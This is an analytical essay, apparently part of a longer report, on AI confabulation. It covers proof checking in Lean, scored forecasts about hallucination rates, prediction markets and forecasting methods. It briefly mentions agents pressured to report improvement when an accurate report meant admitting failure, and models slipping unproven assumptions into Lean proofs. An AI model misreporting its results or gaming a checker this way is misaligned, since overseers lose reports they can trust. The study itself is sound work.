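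Stronger models may also report more accurately. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent investigates a sample of unknown material. The agent has a computer simulation of how heat flows through the sample and a small budget for experiments, and it must report the material's properties with 95% intervals. It isn't told that the simulation may be wrong, for instance by ignoring heat lost through the sides. An agent that relies on a faulty simulation will report precise but false values. When the simulation left out some real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models needed their highest reasoning settings.

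This is evidence that greater capability can reduce errors even in reports that take a lot of work to check. But the setting favours accuracy in one respect, because the agent has a clear question and has to state its uncertainty. Epoch's agents, by contrast, were under pressure to show an improvement, and an accurate report would have meant admitting failure.

### Proofs that a computer can check

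Some claims are very hard to establish but easy to check. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions, and results it has already checked. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof, or how persuasive the explanation sounds.

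If a model confabulates a theorem and uses it in the proof, Lean reports an error. The model could instead declare the theorem as an assumption or leave a placeholder for its proof, but Lean can list every assumption a result depends on. An overseer doesn't need to read the model's logs or repeat its search. The proof may have taken thousands of failed attempts, but these don't weaken the result, unlike the repeated runs in Epoch's experiment.

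The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. The main library also defines division by zero as 0. These conventions are convenient, but someone who overlooks them can correctly prove a statement they didn't intend.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone translating it for the proof checker Lean leaves out "positive" and allows zero, the statement becomes false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept that disproof, but a model's claim to have refuted Fermat's theorem would still be false. The opposite mistake is to add a condition that nothing can meet. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, becomes trivial to prove if the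 formal version covers only numbers that are both even and odd.

Both slips are easy to see in a one-line statement, but a result in current research may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a specialist has to confirm that each new one matches the usual concept. This is still much less work than following a long proof, and it doesn't require trusting the model that wrote the proof.

The method also works for software, where a programmer can prove that a program meets a written specification, but the proof does not catch mistakes in the specification itself. The function that marked an aircraft for maintenance only when it had reached both of its limits would pass if the specification contained the same mistake. Most claims in a legal brief or a literature review have no formal statement, so a kernel cannot check them.

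## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Since soon after ChatGPT came out, some people have predicted that AI models will stop confabulating, and others that they never will. Few of the published forecasts include both a date and a measure, and nobody can score a forecast without them.

### "Largely eliminated by 2025"

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet $25,000 against it. Crovitz quotes the exchange in *AI gets accurate*, including Marcus's complaint that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as being wrong 20% of the time. That figure makes the forecast more specific, though it comes from an opponent's account.

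"By 2025" could mean the start of the year or the end. The table uses the end, which favours Suleyman, and applies the 20% threshold to models released in the second half of 2025.

| Test | Model | Wrong | Below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, with search | GPT-5-thinking | 5% at most | Yes |
| SimpleQA, from memory | Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | No |
| AA-Omniscience, from memory | Claude 4.1 Opus | 31% | No |
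| HalluHard, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% of claims | No |

All these tests use questions meant to be hard for models, and HalluHard also counts true claims with the wrong citation as errors. Suleyman's forecast had probably come true for everyday questions with search switched on. For specialist facts recalled from memory, it came true about a year late, when Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of AA-Omniscience's questions wrong. Marcus objected at the time that nobody should accept news or medical information that is made up a fifth of the time. His objection is a good argument against the threshold, but it doesn't affect whether models met it.

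Incident counts point to the opposite conclusion. The number of court decisions in Charlotin's database tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, although wider use of AI and better detection could have caused this even if the models improved. New products also add incidents. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (August 2026) reported that the betting site Polymarket was publishing AI-generated news timelines that cited nonexistent stories.

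Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set a similar deadline in June 2023. He told an audience in New Delhi that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2023). The two years ended in June 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI had reported that o3 gave false answers to twice as many questions about people as o1 did, and in September it published a paper on why models hallucinate. "A much, much better place" is too vague to score, but people were still talking about the problem.

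Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* reported the optimism of Raza Habib, co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, in April 2024. The headline's deadline passed in April 2025, the same month OpenAI published its report on o3. "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", but hallucination rates were rising in the newest models from OpenAI, the leading developer.

### "This isn't fixable"

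Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable". She argued that language models always make things up, so a correct answer is correct by chance. Her forecast has no deadline, so evidence could refute it but never confirm it. A later result also counts against her argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor and almost as many right ones, which would be very unlikely if nothing in the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

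On 1 August 2023, Bender also published a more useful forecast that if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. This early version of the shift hypothesis treats rarity and difficulty of checking as one thing. The prediction that failures would be in obscure cases has done fairly well, since the shortfall in the reference study became more concentrated on rare topics as models grew, at least until the very best model. Whether readers are less likely to notice the remaining failures is still unknown, because nobody seems to have timed reviewers on the errors of successive models.

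Marcus has repeatedly forecast that confabulation would persist. In GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023), he said that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would continue to hallucinate if they were just bigger versions trained on more data. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence that confabulations would "continue to haunt generative AI". GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra both confabulate, but they don't strictly meet the condition in the 2023 forecast, because OpenAI also changed its training methods.

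These forecasts were right, but they were easy to satisfy. A prediction that errors will persist would come true even if only one reference in a thousand were invented, so its success doesn't show whether errors are becoming rarer. Marcus later counted 16 of 17 high-confidence forecasts for 2025 as correct. The 2026 list, for the year in which the shares of wrong answers fell sharply, has no forecast about confabulation.

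Many researchers were pessimistic too. When AAAI (2025), an association of AI researchers, surveyed its community, around 60% disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. This forecast is hard to score because "soon" and "solved" are imprecise. The most popular remedy was research on new neural network architectures, which 73% considered important, so many respondents probably doubted that current designs would be enough. In July 2026, *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* (Malinga, 2026) quoted Willy Seyama, a start-up founder who still held that no future update could remove false claims, because models work by predicting probable next words.

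Kalai and colleagues take a position between the optimists and the pessimists. In OpenAI's 2025 post, they say that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or search ability, because some questions are impossible to answer. They also say that models can avoid confabulating by abstaining. If they are right, a model's hallucination rate could approach zero while its accuracy stayed well below 100%. The two Gemini 4 models come close to this on AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of no more than about 66%.

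The Decoder reported that OpenAI thinks hallucinations will always be part of language models. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a model that nearly always abstains when it lacks the answer will still sometimes confabulate.

### Fewer errors than people, but more surprising ones

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he suspected that AI models probably hallucinate less than people, but "in more surprising ways" (BusinessGhana, *AI models hallucinate less than humans*). He added that it depends on how one measures it.

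The comparison with people is hard to test. Business Today (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes in internal tests, but a quiz mostly measures knowledge. In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen cites a study that found factual errors in 61% of American newspaper stories and another that estimated doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adult primary care patients. These are rates per story and per patient, so they can't be compared directly with a model's errors per question or per claim.

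Amodei's remark can't be scored as a forecast because it has no date or measure, and it covers both surprising errors that are easy to catch and ones that are hard to catch. Llama 3.2 1B made an obvious error when it listed the same book eight times with different years. Errors are more dangerous when they occur where a competent person would never make one, because overseers may not think to look there.

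### Bets on whether the problem is fixed

Traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, have tried to turn these disagreements into yes-or-no questions. One question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, begins with Bender's remark. Traders put the probability at 5% in June 2025 and 8% in November. Much of the discussion was about what "fixed" meant. One trader argued that a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admits ignorance is more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. The second system is much more accurate, but it makes ten times as many errors.

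A follow-up, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, stood at 40% in February 2026, down from 45% in December. Its creator will judge whole products, including their web search, and has suggested that a 95% reduction in hallucinations would count as a fix. But the creator earlier wrote that the answer would be "no" if a copied prompt could still produce a hallucination.

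These two rules could give opposite answers for the same product. GPT-4o got 61% of SimpleQA's questions wrong from memory, and a 95% reduction would cut that to about 3%. GPT-5-thinking with search already got 5% or less wrong in 2025, close to the limit of what SimpleQA can measure. Yet a determined user could probably still find a way to prompt any current product into confabulating.

Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model* has a much clearer rule. It resolves yes if one of OpenAI's frontier models, without web access, declines SimpleQA questions at least five times as often as it answers them wrongly. That means a hallucination rate of at most one-sixth, or about 17%. GPT-5-thinking declined only once for every eight wrong answers. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, adding a consistency check brought GPT-5 to about three declines per wrong answer. Google's Gemini 4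 models easily exceed five to one on AA-Omniscience, but the question covers only OpenAI.

The probability was 59% in April 2026, but only five people had traded, so the market's precise rule evidently doesn't guarantee a well-informed price. Manifold's *AI honesty #1*, on whether AI will stop hallucinating "random nonsense" by 2027, had 44 traders, though its author may settle it by subjective impression.

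### Three ways to forecast from here

The simplest way to forecast hallucination rates is to extend a benchmark trend. In early 2025, Nielsen plotted the hallucination rates of 72 models on one leaderboard against their release dates. The fitted line fell by 3 percentage points a year and would reach zero in February 2027. Nielsen expected the problem to be insignificant in most fields by then, but not completely gone, because the last cases tend to be the hardest.

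This method assumes that progress will continue at the same pace, and its forecast depends on the shape of the trend. Nielsen's line must have been at about 9% in early 2024 and 6% in early 2025. If the rate instead kept falling by a third each year, it would be 2.7% in early 2027 and would never reach zero. The choice of test matters even more. OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate of 0.8% on Nielsen's leaderboard, but its successor o4-mini gave false answers to 48% of the questions on PersonQA.

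Another method is to extend a curve that relates errors to model size, or to both size and the frequency of facts. This assumes that the relationship holds for models larger than any in the data, and that developers will build them. Nielsen found that errors drop 3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, which would bring them to zero at about 10 trillion parameters, also around 2027. The agreement between the two dates is weak confirmation because both estimates use the same leaderboard, and Nielsen assumes that models grow 100-fold every two years, or tenfold a year, which makes the drop 3 points a year.

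Smith and colleagues' formula accounts for rarity, and its curve levels off above zero. If its slope also applied to AA-Omniscience, going from GPT-5's 41% accuracy to Claude Fable 5.1's 67% would take a model about five times as large. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish the sizes of these models. The curve also can't predict how often a model will guess when it lacks the answer.

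A forecaster can also reason from developers' incentives. Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, because companies and governments that pay for AI insist on trustworthy information. NewsGuard licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for this purpose. Reasoning from incentives assumes that developers gain more from accuracy than from guessing and that they know how to reduce errors.

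Incentives can also encourage hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for rewarding guesses, and Shane Orlick, president of the marketing software company Jasper, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" for customers who wanted ideas. Even when incentives favor reducing hallucinations, they don't determine how quickly that happens. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three years of strong commercial pressure had brought only a moderate reduction.

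Results from OpenAI's models provide a rough test of which method would have predicted the fall in errors during 2026. From GPT-4o's August 2024 version to GPT-5, released about a year later, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 24% to 41%, and the wrong-answer share rose from 45% to 49%. The table extends each trend by another year.

| Basis of the forecast | Wrong-answer share a year after GPT-5 |
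|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share keeps rising by 4 points a year | 53% |
| Accuracy keeps rising by 17 points a year, and the hallucination rate stays at 82% | 34% |
| Actual result for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 22% or less |

Extrapolating the trend in wrong answers would have missed the fall entirely, while extrapolating the trend in accuracy would have predicted about half of it. The rest came from less guessing. Someone reasoning from incentives could have expected this, but not its timing. A forecaster could have predicted the gain in knowledge from a size curve only by knowing how large the new models would be. This test uses two models from one developer, and the right trend is easier to pick with hindsight, but it suggests forecasting knowledge and guessing separately and then multiplying them.

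### A sample question about checking cost

Bender's forecast comes closest to predicting how much effort checking will take, but it gives no date or number. Nobody seems to have published a forecast on this subject that could be scored. The following question is only an example of what one might look like.

*Will a study published by 31 December 2028 find that a leading 2028 model's false claims take reviewers at least twice as long to expose as those of a leading December 2026 model?*

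- Both models answer the same 1,000 requests, drawn at random from real use, with web search switched on. Researchers save the older model's answers in case its developer withdraws it.
- Specialists with no time limit identify the false claims. The researchers pick 200 from each model at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and mix them with an equal number of true claims.
- Other reviewers judge each claim without knowing which model made it, and may use any source. If a reviewer accepts a false claim or can't settle it within an hour, its time counts as 60 minutes.
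- The answer is "yes" if the newer model's median time is at least twice the older model's, and "no" if it is less.
- The question is void if no study follows these rules, or if the older model's median is above 30 minutes, since the one-hour limit would then make doubling impossible.

Drawing requests at random avoids the bias of tests that keep only the questions current models get wrong. Including true claims exposes reviewers who reject everything. Reviewing 400 false claims and 400 true ones would take about 67 hours at five minutes each, roughly the pace of the students who checked HalluHard's citations. It would take 800 hours if every review ran to the one-hour limit. The specialists' search for false claims would take additional time.
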